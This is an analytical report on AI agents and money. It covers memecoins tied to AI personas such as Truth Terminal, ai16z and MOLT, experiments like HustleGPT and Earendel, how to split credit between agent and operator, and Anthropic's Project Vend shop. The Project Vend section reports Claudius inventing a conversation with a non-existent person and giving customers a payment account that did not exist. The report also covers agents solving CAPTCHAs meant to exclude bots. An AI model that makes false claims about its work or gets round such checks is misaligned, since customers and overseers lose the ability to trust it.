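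The pool formula also leaves out what other people infer from a sale. When a coin has value only because a particular bot endorses it, a sale from the bot's wallet is terrible news. Ayrey evidently understood this. ChainCatcher reported that in January 2025 he and a committee advising on the wallet arranged to sell the 15 million Fartcoin privately to an anonymous buyer, who agreed not to resell in a way that would affect the market. None of those coins went into a public pool, but Fartcoin still fell 13% in a day after the news came out (Amaral, 2025, *FARTCOIN Price Plummets as Terminal of Truths Dumps $25 Million*). Memecoins often move that much for no clear reason, however.

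This sale is the best evidence that the bot's fame produced real money and not just paper gains. Amaral puts it at $25 million. That may be too high, since 15 million coins at $1.45 come to about $22 million, and a buyer who promises not to resell quickly will usually want a discount. But even half of Amaral's figure would be far more than any agent has earned by running a business. Ayrey said the foundation he had set up for the bot could now afford to hire a team, give grants and buy computing hardware. He put part of the proceeds into GOAT as a long-term holding, which has since lost most of its value.

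### How much of it was the bot's doing

The bot's posts did help attract money. Andreessen noticed the bot when it had almost no audience, so its posts must have been entertaining enough to hold the interest of a very rich reader. It asked him for money, and he gave it some. It also posted repeatedly that it wanted a token, and within months there was one. Someone who believes that agents will be good at attracting capital can fairly cite all of this.

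Truth Terminal only wrote posts, which Ayrey approved. It didn't create GOAT, trade it or negotiate the Fartcoin sale. Its model, Llama 70B, was not among the most capable even in 2024, and the personality that people liked came partly from a coding mistake. If general ability had been the main reason it made money, stronger models with X accounts should have done better. Another AI account on X, called Fi, had a coin launched in its honour shortly before GOAT. The same crypto bots and speculators were active, but Lazar reports that Fi's coin "didn't take off". Fi didn't have Andreessen's backing, but it may also have been less funny, and two bots are too few to separate these explanations.

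Luck must also have played a large part. *What Auditing 832,941 Pump.fun Launches Taught Me About Memecoin "Success"* (Kamat, 2026) found that only 0.198% of those launches, about 1,650 coins, "graduated" within 24 hours, meaning that they attracted enough purchases to move from Pump.fun's launch system to an ordinary trading pool. Even a coin that graduates is still very far from being worth a billion dollars. An endorsement from a popular bot surely improves the odds, but Blockworks notes that hundreds of people had been pushing their own tokens at Truth Terminal for months before October, so GOAT was one of many candidates. Market conditions were also unusually favorable, with what Fortune called a resurgence of interest in memecoins that autumn.

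The same mechanism works without any AI. Donald Trump announced a memecoin to his followers in January 2025. Fortune (2026) reported that it reached $75.35 and had fallen to $1.68 by July 2026, a drop of 97%. The big difference is who got the money. Trump's affiliates own about 80% of the supply, and he earns a fee whenever someone buys or sells the coin. Truth Terminal was given 0.19% of GOAT, so other people owned nearly all of the value its posts helped create. Even at GOAT's peak value of $1.36 billion, Truth Terminal's original share was worth $2.6 million on paper.

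A more capable agent could probably do better by launching the coin itself, keeping a larger share, collecting fees on trades and selling gradually while buyers were still arriving. But buyers might well object. GOAT appealed to them partly because its ten largest holders had only about 10% of the supply, and a coin owned mostly by its promoter might never have risen so far. Better planning would also do little to enlarge the audience or keep it interested. GOAT lost more than 60% of its value in the month after its peak, while the bot was still posting.

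## Whether attention windfalls recur

Windfalls like Truth Terminal's do recur. Traders have attached coins to AI systems in at least three waves, in spring 2023, in the winter of 2024–25 and in early 2026, and each wave included a coin worth more than $90 million on paper. Most of the coins then lost nearly all their value, and very little of the money went to an AI agent.

### The coin GPT-4 designed

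Rhett Mankind launched Turbo, the coin he made by following GPT-4's instructions, a year and a half before GOAT. His first attempt failed when a bot bought nearly all of the coins, after he had paid $500 on top of his $69 budget to put them on the blockchain. His Twitter followers voted to try again, and GPT-4 suggested crowdfunding, with each investor receiving coins in proportion to what they paid in. This made it harder for one buyer to take the whole supply at the start.

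The Block reported that Turbo's market capitalisation nearly reached $100 million that May. Mankind sold enough coins to afford a house, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez, and still had a little over 10% of the supply, worth about $7.7 million on paper. One fan paid about $539 for a million coins, which were worth twice that a week later. GPT-4 had no wallet and received nothing, while OpenAI received $20 a month for Mankind's subscription.

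Turbo also lasted. According to DEXTools' *What Is Turbo Coin (TURBO)?*, major exchanges still listed it three years later, and its market capitalisation had at times been in or near the hundreds of millions. DEXTools makes tools for memecoin traders and has a reason to be enthusiastic, but the coin clearly survived. GPT-4's part was over within weeks, and the coin's holders kept it going by setting up a chat group, getting it onto a price-tracking site and running an art contest.

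### The boom after GOAT

The combined market capitalisation of agent tokens peaked at $20 billion on 6 January 2025, three months after GOAT's launch, and soon fell to $11.3 billion, according to Blockworks' *AI agent sector suffers 44% market cap wipeout*.

One of the largest was ai16z, a play on the name of Andreessen's firm, a16z. It launched in October 2024 and presented itself as a venture fund run by an AI agent. *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (Yu, Zhao and Sui, 2026) reports that its value peaked at $2.72 billion on 9 January 2025. The fund's treasury never held more than $23 million, so buyers at the peak were paying at least 118 times what the fund owned. They can't have been paying for its investments, which they could have bought separately for under 1% of the price.

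By the end of November 2025 the treasury was down to about $139,000. In August 2026 the token was worth about $305,000, according to The Defiant's *Eliza Labs' Shaw Walters Says ai16z Token Is 'Dead'*. That was roughly 0.01% of its peak.

Burwick Law had sued the project in April on behalf of holders, alleging that its founder, Shaw Walters, and other insiders controlled the supposedly autonomous fund. According to The Block's *Eliza Labs founder declares native token 'dead,' winds down foundation* (2026), Walters called the claim ridiculous but said the project couldn't afford to fight it, and he settled by handing over what remained of the treasury. No court therefore decided how much the agent had really done. The project's own developers had told Yu and his co-authors that "LLMs cannot trade well" without human insight.

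The most successful wallet in the study gained $158.2 million from ai16z. According to an article on the crypto exchange MEXC, the lawsuit alleged that one trader took $39 million in profit on 11 January 2025 and that almost 40% of a later allocation of new tokens went to insiders.

Virtuals Protocol let anyone launch an agent with its own token, and more than 17,000 agents had launched by September 2025. Buyers need the platform's coin, VIRTUAL, to buy an agent's token, so demand for any agent's token also creates demand for VIRTUAL. The platform has done far better than the agents on it. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) values VIRTUAL at $409 million, about 90% of the combined value of the 13 listed projects it covers. Most of those projects' application tokens are worth less than $1 million.

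Those agents also received very little of the value that traders gave their tokens. Vader AI's token peaked at $142.6 million, but the agent's wallet never contained more than $27,470. Axelrod's token peaked at $22.7 million, and its wallet peaked at $2,244. Another Virtuals agent, aixbt, posts commentary on crypto markets. Its token fell less than its rivals' in January 2025 and still had 421,080 holders that November, when the agent's wallet contained $3,393.

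Zerebro, a token from outside Virtuals, was worth $44 million by May 2025, according to The Defiant's *Zerebro Co-Founder Jeffy Yu Found Alive After Faked Death*. The article also reports that a coin named after the co-founder surged and then crashed by 86.8%. Yu and his co-authors found that 24% of the wallets that had held Zerebro made money, including one that made $20.1 million.

### OpenClaw and Moltbook

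The third wave came from two products that many people heard of in the same few weeks. OpenClaw is a free program for running an agent on one's own computer. Moltbook, which opened in January 2026, is a social network where only AI agents are supposed to post. However, Huamani (2026) notes in *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world* that some people appear to have posed as agents.

A memecoin called MOLT appeared at about the same time. It rose more than 1,800% in 24 hours after Marc Andreessen, who was also the investor in Truth Terminal's case, followed Moltbook's account, according to BlockEden.xyz's *Moltbook and Social AI Agents* (2026). MOLT reached $93 million and then fell 75% within days. DL News' *What is Moltbook?* could not confirm that Moltbook's team was involved with the coin. The security firm CertiK recorded a brief recovery to $12 million when Meta bought Moltbook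 in March. CoinMarketCap's *Moltbook price* later showed a market capitalisation of about $209,000.

OpenClaw's earlier name, Clawd, also inspired a coin. The ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre, reports that CLAWD reached a value of $16 million before OpenClaw's developer, Peter Steinberger, called it a scam and said he would "never do a coin". FastBull reports that his denial cut the coin's value from about $8 million to under $800,000.

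A second coin called CLAWD was closer to the Truth Terminal pattern. The programmer Austin Griffith had made an agent with a crypto wallet, and a day later a stranger launched a coin in its honour and directed all the trading fees to the agent. Fees are a better gift than coins because the agent can collect them without having to sell coins and crash the price.

Other agents could collect fees by launching coins themselves on a site called Clawnch. By 3 February they had earned more than $1.3 million from over 8,600 coins, according to The Defiant's *Base AI Agent Ecosystem Surges as AI Social Platform Moltbook Goes Viral*. That is an average of about $150 per coin.

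| Coin | Highest market capitalisation | Later value | Who made money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turbo | Close to $100 million in May 2023, possibly more later | Still on major exchanges in 2026 | Rhett Mankind and early buyers |
| ai16z | $2.72 billion in January 2025 | $305,000 in August 2026 | Early holders, one of whom gained $158.2 million |
| CLAWD, the coin Steinberger disowned | $16 million in early 2026 | Under $800,000 soon after his denial | Presumably its anonymous creators |
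| MOLT | $93 million in January 2026 | $209,000 later in 2026 | Presumably early buyers who sold within days |

### Who gains and who loses

Yu and his co-authors traced 925,323 wallets that had held the tokens of eleven agent projects, including Truth Terminal, ai16z and Zerebro. By the end of February 2026, 28% of the wallets had made money and 62% had lost it. The top 1% of the winners, 2,590 wallets, made 81.4% of the gains, or about $700,000 each. The other winners averaged about $1,600. In every project, the median wallet broke even or lost no more than $30.

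The wallets lost $191.7 million overall, but about $166 million of that came from Aiccelerate DAO, which had 1% of the wallets. Holders of the other ten projects lost about $26 million in total, which is small compared with the winners' $2.2 billion. Gains and losses nearly cancel because early holders of a memecoin can only be paid by later ones.

The study probably understates what insiders made. It infers purchases from daily changes in each wallet's balance, so a founder who received free coins appears to have bought them at that day's price.

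Pump.fun's pricing puts late buyers at a disadvantage because each purchase raises the price for the next buyer, as *Resisting Manipulative Bots in Meme Coin Copy Trading* (2026) explains. Fraud makes this worse. *A Midsummer Meme's Dream* (2025) examined 34,988 memecoins and identified 707 that more than doubled in price. It describes how promoters of such coins inflate the price before selling, or take the money out of the trading pool and disappear.

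Agent tokens with some product behind them have held up better. *Web3 × AI Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, since updated) followed 275 tokens from April 2025 to September 2026, and 195 were still trading at the end. In a smaller group of 59 survivors, the median token kept 21.8% of its value and six rose in value. But the sample includes large infrastructure projects and leaves out tokens listed only as AI memecoins, so these results are too favourable to apply to personas. Even in this sample, two-thirds of the 979 tokens that existed in September 2026 were worth less than $1 million.

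### Why novelty fades

In October 2024, an AI promoting a coin was strange enough to be news, but journalists had less reason to write about the next one. Something similar happens to businesses. The AI-run café in Stockholm, for example, had more customers when it was new than later.

Traders also learn from earlier rallies. Someone who missed GOAT knows to buy the next such coin within hours and sell it sooner. If enough people do this, the price rises and collapses before the arrival of the general public, whose money sustained the earlier rallies. GOAT took 38 days to peak, and MOLT took about two. Two coins are weak evidence, but rallies have also shortened among smaller cryptocurrencies generally. The median rally lasted 20 days in 2025, compared with 40 to 60 days in earlier years, according to Bloomberg's *Crypto's Fringe Collapses as $40 Billion in Altcoin Bets Vanish* (2026). Short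 rallies are a particular problem for an agent with a large holding, because it needs time to sell.

A persona's windfall comes from its own audience. Most fans who buy its coin lose money, whereas a singer's fans get the concert they paid for. Some will enjoy the gamble and buy again, but many presumably won't.

Still, the fading hasn't been steady. ai16z's peak was about 27 times as high as Turbo's had been twenty months earlier, so Turbo hadn't used up the joke in 2023. New technology can make an old joke fresh, and the whole crypto market was booming by the time of ai16z's peak. MOLT's peak was only about 3% of ai16z's, but it might have been much higher in a stronger market.

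### More personas, less for each

Even if people stay interested, more personas will compete for their money. If the total money grows fivefold and the number of personas grows a hundredfold, the average take per persona falls by 95%.

The number can easily grow that fast. A single OpenClaw bot registered more than 500,000 accounts on Moltbook, according to the security firm Codekeeper. On one day in January 2025, people launched over 70,000 memecoins on Pump.fun (Fortune, 2025). *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) found that 62.8% of the 2.3 million posts in Moltbook's first two months came from agents creating tokens. Most of those agents were separate from the ones holding conversations, so the new coins came with very little entertainment.

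Shen and colleagues' data show some dilution. Between March 2025 and August 2026, the number of listed agent projects in their sample rose from 387 to 854, while their combined value fell from $23.12 billion to $15.19 billion. The average value per project fell by 70%, from about $60 million to $18 million. These are market values, not sums that agents received, but the agents' takings are unlikely to have risen.

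Dilution discourages new entrants. The number of new agents on Virtuals fell from a peak of 1,300 a day to fewer than ten, according to BlockEden.xyz (2026), a blockchain vendor. But people will keep starting personas as long as the average one earns more than it costs to run. That cost is low and falling, so average earnings could settle at a few dollars.

A few very large wins make up much of the total, so the average is a poor guide to what most personas earn. The table shows what happens when ten personas sharing $10 million become 1,000 sharing $50 million, assuming that the second most popular persona earns half as much as the most popular, the third earns a third as much, and so on.

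| | 10 personas | 1,000 personas |
|---|---|---|
| Total money | $10 million | $50 million |
| Average take | $1 million | $50,000 |
| Largest take | $3.4 million | $6.7 million |
| Median take | $626,000 | $13,300 |

The average falls by 95% and the median by 98%, yet the largest windfall nearly doubles. Newspapers would report a record windfall in a year when the typical persona received far less than before. This pattern still overstates what the less successful personas would receive, since most real memecoins attract almost nobody.

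Attention on Moltbook was at least this uneven. The investor Tunguz found that two authors received 44% of all upvotes. One of them was a site administrator, and fake accounts may have cast many of the votes, so the figure may reflect Moltbook's opening weeks more than agents in general.

Some AI persona will probably attract another attention windfall, and the windfalls may even grow, but neither fact makes starting a new persona a good investment for an operator.

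### Could a better agent hold an audience?

Someone who expects capital to flow to AI could reasonably reply that human entertainers also depend on attention, and some keep it for decades by producing new material. A more capable agent could invent new jokes as the old ones wear out, run hundreds of personas to see which people like, and build a following that pays every month instead of once.

A better agent would produce better material, but this pays only while rivals lack an equally good model. If a thousand operators have equally funny personas, they will be competing for the same limited amount of people's time and money.

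Running many personas has the same weakness. An operator with 100 personas in a market of 1,000 might expect a tenth of the money, but if every other operator also multiplies its personas by 100, the first operator's share falls back to where it started. Some operators already run many personas. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) found an identical token-creating message 2,411 times on Moltbook under 136 agent names, and concluded that a small number of operators were probably running many of the agents that promoted tokens. Repeating one message is crude, and a capable agent could give each persona its own voice.

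A lasting audience would matter most, because regular payments from people who like a persona are revenue that doesn't depend on traders losing money. The best example is probably Neuro-sama, an AI character that chats, sings and plays games on the streaming site Twitch. It began streaming in December 2022 and was still drawing large audiences in 2025, with income from subscriptions and donations. This is strong evidence that people will pay to watch an AI for years. But its programmer, Vedal, often appears on the stream and keeps improving the software, so Neuro-sama is more like one member of a duo than an agent with its own audience. We also can't tell from one success how many AI streamers failed.

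The personas that became famous through coins offer weaker evidence. Aixbt's 421,080 token holders aren't a measure of its readership, because someone can forget a worthless coin in a wallet for years. GOAT's collapse also suggests that a bot's followers don't necessarily keep buying what it recommends.

Felix, an OpenClaw agent, turned attention into sales. Its operator, the writer Nat Eliason, told it to make a product overnight and sell it the next day, and it wrote a $29 guide to setting up OpenClaw. In Bankless' *Building a Million Dollar Zero Human Company with OpenClaw* (2026), Eliason says his appearance on another podcast brought so many orders that Felix began to miss customers' emails. Its revenue was almost $80,000 by early March and $177,417 later that spring, according to The Next New Thing.

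Felix updates the guide every week or so and sends the new version to everyone who has bought it, as one would to keep an audience. But Eliason's posts, some with hundreds of thousands of views, brought in the first customers, many of whom wanted the guide because OpenClaw was new. Felix's sales in 2028, when OpenClaw will no longer be new, would be a better test of whether the attention recurs.

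## How much the agent earned and how much its operator did

In a text interview, Felix wrote "I earned $177,000", according to Mixergy's *How Nat Eliason’s OpenClaw earned $177,417*. Its operator, Nat Eliason, could fairly dispute that Felix earned this alone. He was posting about the agent before it had a name, and he told Bankless that one early picture of a Mac mini, which he presented as his first employee, got a million views.

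Most stories about agents that made money raise the same problem. Four tests help to work out whose earnings they were:

1. Who made the decisions? Someone who can veto everything an agent does is partly responsible for whatever goes ahead, even if he rarely uses the veto.
2. Who did the work? This includes dull jobs, such as opening accounts and answering calls.
3. Who supplied the audience and the capital?
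4. What would have come in without each party?

Nobody can observe what would have happened without the agent or its operator, so how much each contributed is always an estimate. The cost of replacing the agent sets an upper limit on its contribution. If an operator could pay someone $500 to do all of the agent's work equally well, the agent added at most $500, however much the business made.

### Truth Terminal and its editor

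Andy Ayrey has not always described his part in Truth Terminal's posts the same way. In July 2024, after Marc Andreessen's gift, he said that the bot's "tweets are its own" but that he filtered them "to check for isms and infohazards", according to International Business Times' *Permissionless Funding*. ("Isms" presumably covers racism and sexism, and an infohazard is information that could do harm.) Know Your Meme's *Truth Terminal* (2024) quotes another of his posts from that month as saying that "there's no unsupervised posting yet". In October, Protos reported that he had admitted the bot often relied on human discretion.

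Besides filtering posts, Ayrey chose between possible ones. "I select branches", he told the Collective Intelligence Project. A language model can continue the same text in many ways, so a person can pick one continuation and let the model go on from there. If Ayrey had ten to choose from at each of three steps, he would be deciding which of 1,000 possible posts people saw. Some of the comic judgement would then be his, even though the model wrote all the words.

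IQ.wiki's *Andy Ayrey* claims the bot runs its Twitter account "without human involvement", which contradicts what Ayrey said about July. His role in October is less clear. The Information reports that the bot began to hype GOAT without his prompting. He may have approved those posts one at a time, or he may have relaxed his supervision by then, as the word "yet" suggests he intended to. Either way, he could have stopped them. He told Pirate Wires there are things he doesn't let the bot tweet.

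Apart from the writing, Ayrey did nearly all the work, including building the bot's tools and managing its wallet. Andreessen and the crypto traders supplied the capital and most of the audience.

The bot would have earned nothing if Ayrey hadn't run it. Ayrey would still have had his website of strange conversations without the bot, but he would have struggled to get $50,000 from a stranger by telling jokes himself. Andreessen knew that the money was really going to Ayrey, but that doesn't explain why he sent it. GOAT's fans apparently gave some credit to each of them, since IQ.wiki reports that Ayrey had received 1.25 million GOAT as gifts and the bot had received 1.93 million.

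### HustleGPT

On 15 March 2023, the day after GPT-4 came out, the brand designer Jackson Greathouse Fall asked it to act as HustleGPT, "an entrepreneurial AI", and turn $100 into as much money as it could. Fall was its "human counterpart", according to Fortune (2023), and promised to buy whatever it told him to.

On The Startup Ideas Podcast, Fall recalled that GPT-4's first plan was to buy a lawnmower for $50 and print some flyers. He vetoed it because he wanted to stay at his computer. GPT-4 then proposed Green Gadget Guru, a website that would recommend eco-friendly products and earn commission on sales. After that, Fall mostly followed GPT-4's instructions, and used the first logo prompt it wrote even though he thought it was a bad idea.

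Later accounts changed the meaning of one figure from the experiment. In his Twitter thread, Fall (2023) gave his cash on hand as $1,378.84. Mercury's *How to use AI to bootstrap* (2023) describes this as the amount HustleGPT raised in a single day, and Mein-MMO's *User gives ChatGPT 100 dollars to "make as much profit as possible"* describes it as the company's earnings. Fall's version is the most reliable. The balance included his own $100, and nearly all the rest came from people who wanted a stake.

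One investor paid $500 for 2% of the company, so Fall valued the whole at $25,000. Another had paid $100 for 4% of the revenue, which by similar arithmetic would make the company worth $2,500. Mercury writes that Fall took no more funding after that first day, but he claimed about $7,800 after four days, according to The Hustle's *What happened with HustleGPT*.

The business itself took in $130 from customers, while investors put in about 60 times as much. Mercury reports that most of the revenue came from promoted tweets and none from sales on the website. Half of the revenue was probably a $65 payment from the podcast's host, Greg Isenberg, who had known Fall since 2014 and wanted to advertise a newsletter.

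Fall's audience explains most of this. He had fewer than 4,000 followers before the experiment and over 100,000 ten days later. GPT-4 was part of the attraction, since people came to watch a man take orders from a chatbot. They did not come for the website, which never got beyond one article and some placeholder text. When a reporter asked about the missing content, Fall called the site an "AI directed website moving at human speed". The site later disappeared, and Dupré could not establish whether the investors' money ever went into the business (*Remember That Guy Who Gave ChatGPT $100 to Start a Business?*).

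Within two days, about 250 people had joined a chat group to run their own experiments, some with Fall's prompt almost word for word. They had the same model as Fall but presumably far smaller audiences, so their earnings would be much better evidence of what GPT-4 could add than the money Fall received.

### Postcards and prompt packs

Two stories from 2026 involve agents that could act for themselves. In the first, the podcast The Koerner Office claimed that an OpenClaw agent was making $8,000 a month by itself. Automation Labs disputed this in a Medium article. The details here come from ClawBeat's *An OpenClaw Agent ‘Made $8K/mo.’ A Human Closed All 17 Clients* (2026), an AI-generated summary of that article, so they are third-hand and may contain errors. By this account, the agent looked for prospects and sent 350 postcards, but a human salesperson closed all 17 clients and an existing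 marketing agency did the work the clients paid for.

The postcards cost about $400 in postage and $20 in model costs. If all 17 clients came from them, nearly 5% of the recipients signed up, at a cost of about $25 each before the salesperson's time. Each client then paid about $470 a month. That is an impressive result for a mailing, but the agency could presumably have found someone else to list 350 businesses and design a card. If a freelancer would have done this equally well for $1,000, the agent saved the agency about $1,000, once. The $8,000 a month is the agency's revenue, and the account omits most of the cost of earning it.

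Earendel, another OpenClaw agent, did far more of its own work. In February 2026 its owner gave it $50 and told it to earn enough for a $750 Mac mini. It wrote and designed two packs of AI prompts, built a website to sell them and set up sales tracking. The owner reports in *I gave my AI agent $50* that it earned $880.30 in net revenue in a week, after which the owner bought the computer. The owner doesn't mention model costs.

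The owner set up the software, approved tweets, accepted or rejected the agent's ideas, and clicked through CAPTCHAs, the tests websites use to keep programs out. The owner also posted about the experiment on Reddit. One post got more than 200,000 views on the second day, and downloads rose from 43 to 156.

By the fifth day, traffic from that Reddit post had faded and revenue had only just passed $25. About $855, or 97% of the total, arrived over the next two days. Some of these late buyers may still have heard of Earendel through Reddit, and others through its own posts on X, where the story of its origin got 13 times as many impressions as its posts about sales figures.

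At least eight of Earendel's 26 paid sales were of a pack that anyone could download for free, so at most 18 were of the pack with a $12 minimum price. Buyers therefore had to pay at most $216 in total. At least $664, about three-quarters of the income, was voluntary, and one person in Brazil paid $185. The owner thought that people were "voting for the experiment". Most of the income was therefore closer to the gifts that Truth Terminal received than to ordinary sales.

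### A fair split

Suppose an operator would earn $1,000 without the agent, the agent would earn nothing without the operator, and together they earn $10,000. If we credit each party with what would be lost without it, the agent gets $9,000 and the operator gets $10,000. That adds up to $19,000, which is more than they earned.

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a solution in 1953. The parties join one at a time, each gets credit for what it adds on joining, and we average the results over all possible orders. With two parties there are two orders:

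- If the operator joins first, the operator adds 1 and the agent adds 9.
- If the agent joins first, the agent adds 0 and the operator adds 10.

The agent's share is (9 + 0)/2 = 4.5, and the operator's is (1 + 10)/2 = 5.5. These do add up to 10. If *T* is what they earn together, and *O* and *A* are what the operator and the agent would earn alone, the agent's share is

(*T* − *O* + *A*)/2

The split depends on who counts as a party. Suppose the operator is two people, a programmer and a publicist, and both must take part to earn either the 1 or the 10. The three parties can join in six orders. The agent adds 9 in the two orders where it joins last and 0 in the other four, so its share is 18/6 = 3. That is a third less than with a single operator, although the agent does the same work. Any split of Truth Terminal's money would likewise depend on whether one counts Andreessen, the creator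 of GOAT and the traders who spread the news.

The same rule applies roughly to HustleGPT. Fall would probably have raised nothing that week without GPT-4, which would certainly have raised nothing without him. Splitting the roughly $7,800 equally gives each of them about $3,900.

### What to extrapolate

By that split, GPT-4 earned more than four times what much newer models took in with all fifteen MMM-Bench businesses. The split is a poor measure of an agent's ability to make money, though it may be a fair way to divide what Fall and GPT-4 raised together.

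A forecast about agents that get capital for themselves needs a different number, namely what an agent earns when nobody is helping it. In the example this is 0. It can stay at 0 while the agent's fair share grows, and it can rise while the fair share falls:

| Situation | Operator alone | Agent alone | Together | Agent's fair share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original example | 1 | 0 | 10 | 4.5 |
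| The operator's posts about the agent go viral | 1 | 0 | 100 | 49.5 |
| The agent learns to sell without help | 1 | 4 | 10 | 6.5 |
| The agent learns to sell, but the operator finds other software that is nearly as good | 8 | 4 | 10 | 3 |

When the posts go viral, the agent's fair share rises elevenfold, but the agent still can't earn anything by itself. When the operator finds other software, the agent's share drops to 3 because it is easier to replace, yet it can now earn 4 alone. The amount an agent can earn alone matters much more than its share for whether agents could accumulate money independently.

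Every agent has an operator, so it is reasonable to say that an agent earned money "alone" if its operator provided a fixed stake and the usual accounts, then did nothing until the trial ended. The operator must also keep quiet about the experiment, because otherwise the agent gets free publicity, as Earendel did.

Earnings alone can also hide progress. If selling a product takes ten steps and an agent can do nine of them, it earns nothing, just like an agent that can do none. Its income might then jump when it learns the last step. So it helps to record how many hours of human work each agent needs as well as how much money it makes. A fall from 40 hours a week to two would be a sign that the agent's earnings may not stay at zero.

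### Help as a crutch

One view is that better models will no longer need human help. Fall's experience in 2023 supports this. He told Isenberg that GPT-4 lacked the ability to act. It had helped him write code for a website in ten minutes, but it couldn't log in, install the code and publish the result. Agents can now do all of that, and a comparison with Earendel shows how much work moved from the human to the software in three years.

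| Task | HustleGPT, 2023 | Earendel, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing what to sell | GPT-4, after Fall's veto | The agent, with its owner's approval |
| Building and publishing the website | Fall, on GPT-4's instructions | The agent |
| Keeping track of the money | Fall | The agent |
| Setting up the tools and accounts | Fall | Mostly the owner |
| Posting on social media | Fall | The agent on X, with its owner's approval; the owner on Reddit |

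Some of the owner's remaining jobs, such as uploading files to certain websites, were too awkward for the software. Agents with better models and tools will probably be able to do these soon. The owner also had to solve CAPTCHAs, which websites use deliberately to block bots. If agents get better at passing them, websites have a reason to invent harder ones or ask for identity documents.

Approvals depend on what the operator wants. A more reliable agent gives its operator less reason to read every tweet, but as the sums grow, mistakes become more expensive and other people try harder to cause them. Ayrey supervised Truth Terminal's crypto dealings more strictly after it got rich. According to Pirate Wires, the bot once promoted a token because somebody had threatened to throw it into a bathtub with a microwave. Ayrey eventually built a filter that reduced its dealings with crypto promoters.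 A more capable model might have ignored the threat, but if it had more money, it would also have attracted more determined promoters.

A better model also doesn't automatically come with an audience. Fall and Eliason posted to people who already followed them, and Earendel's owner knew where on Reddit to tell the story. An agent could build its own following over time. Earendel had over 1,100 followers on X after a few weeks, though many of them presumably came through its owner.

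### Help that an agent hires or attracts

A different reply is that agents can rely on people and still earn money themselves, as a restaurant owner does when the cooks make all the food. If an agent can find people, persuade them to help and pay them out of its income, their help is an ordinary business expense.

Freelancers wrote to Fall asking to work for HustleGPT. One web developer wanted a share of the proceeds instead of a fee, and he immediately accepted GPT-4's offer of 1.5% of revenue on condition that he stayed for a year. When CNN invited Fall for an interview, GPT-4 advised him to use the airtime to recruit a designer and a writer, according to Mercury. Truth Terminal's requests to Andreessen included a stipend for its "creator", the Daily Dot reported. Ayrey told the Collective Intelligence Project that the bot had persuaded him to act on its behalf "through the sheer force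 of its humor and stickiness".

These examples are weaker than they first appear. The developer's 1.5% of $130 in revenue comes to $1.95, and the website closed well before the year was up. The project's audience of 20 million, which Fall had supplied, probably interested him more than the money. Ayrey built the bot as part of his research into how ideas spread, so he was hardly a stranger whom it won over. Pirate Wires describes him as "committed to the bit" of treating it as a sovereign being, so his remarks about being persuaded may be partly a performance. He also had those 1.25 million GOAT, worth about $875,000 on paper at the 25 October 2024 price.

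Andreessen is a better example of a helper the bot attracted, because he had no part in making it. But people who help an agent because it amuses them are unlikely to do so every day for years, and even less likely to do its accounts, so it would need to pay for that work.

One can test whether an agent could afford its helpers by subtracting the market price of everything it got free from its revenue. Suppose Earendel's owner spent 20 hours on the project and would want $25 an hour, and an advertiser would pay $5 per thousand views on Reddit. Labour would then cost Earendel $500 and publicity $1,000, turning its $880 of revenue into a loss of about $620 before model costs. These prices are guesses, and paid advertising might have brought fewer buyers than a sincere post from a proud owner. But if an agent still made a profit after such charges, it could reasonably be said to earn its own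 money, even if people did half the work.

How much the agent must pay for help also depends on whether it can get that help from someone else. In the earlier example, the operator alone earns 1 and the two together earn 10. If thousands of people could do the operator's job and would otherwise earn 1, the agent could hire one of them for slightly more than that and keep almost 9. If only one person can do it, that person can demand nearly all of the 10, because the agent earns nothing without them. Neither Truth Terminal nor HustleGPT could have replaced its human operator, although Ayrey and Fall could each have switched to another model.

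## Reliability: what AI-run shops have earned and lost

Running a shop requires an agent to get hundreds of routine decisions right, whereas a persona can get rich from a few good posts. The agent must reorder milk before it runs out, price goods above cost, and remember what it has already bought. Current models can do each of these tasks once. The shops that Andon Labs has set up since 2025 test whether agents keep doing them for months.

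### Project Vend's bad start

The shop in Project Vend was a small refrigerator with baskets on top and an iPad for self-checkout, in the lunchroom of Anthropic's San Francisco office. Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran it under the name Claudius. Anthropic says Claudius could search the web, change prices, and chat on Slack with customers, who were Anthropic employees. It could also write to a wholesaler, which was really Andon Labs.

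A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and the shop's full history was too long to fit. Claudius had a note-taking tool, but it lost track of anything it didn't write down or look up.

Claudius did some individual tasks well. When an employee asked for the Dutch chocolate milk Chocomel, it quickly found two suppliers. But it was bad at pricing. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which costs $15 online, Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind. After someone jokingly ordered a tungsten cube and others followed, it bought a lot of metal cubes and sold them for less than it had paid, which caused the steepest fall in the shop's value. For a while, it also told customers to send payments to an account that didn't exist.

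Claudius gave Anthropic employees a 25% discount, although nearly all its customers were Anthropic employees. If it bought a drink for $2 and listed it at $2.50, it would make 50 cents at full price but lose 12.5 cents with the discount. When an employee questioned the policy, Claudius agreed and announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

On 31 March 2025, Claudius invented a conversation with a non-existent Andon Labs employee called Sarah. The next morning it promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. It soon returned to normal, and Anthropic never worked out what had caused the episode.

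Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius. It also predicted that better tools and smarter models would fix many of the failures, and the second phase tested that prediction.

### What changed in the second phase

Claudius moved to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, according to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025). Its inventory system now always showed what it had paid for each item. It also got a web browser, software to track customers and orders, reminders, and a way to collect payment before ordering. The business added a second machine in San Francisco and one each in New York and London.

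As the phase went on, weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. Anthropic counts mandatory procedures among the most effective changes. Before answering a request for a new product, Claudius had to research its price and delivery time instead of guessing. It then quoted higher prices and longer waits, but both were more realistic.

A second agent, Seymour Cash, was less useful. Anthropic made it chief executive, with the power to set targets and approve financial decisions. Discounts then fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But Cash approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment of customers as it denied, and it tripled refunds, which give up an item's full price rather than part of it, as discounts do. In one message, Cash told Claudius to "execute with discipline" but miscalculated how far the shop was from its quarterly target, giving $12,287.25 when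 the figures in the same message implied $12,350.80. The two agents also chatted through some nights about "eternal transcendence".

Cash and Claudius ran on the same model, so Cash tended to miss the same things Claudius did. Anthropic suspects the business may have started making money despite Cash, its chief executive. A third agent, which designed T-shirts and other merchandise, did better, probably because it had a separate job. It even made a profit on some of the tungsten cubes, helped by a laser etching machine that Andon Labs had bought.

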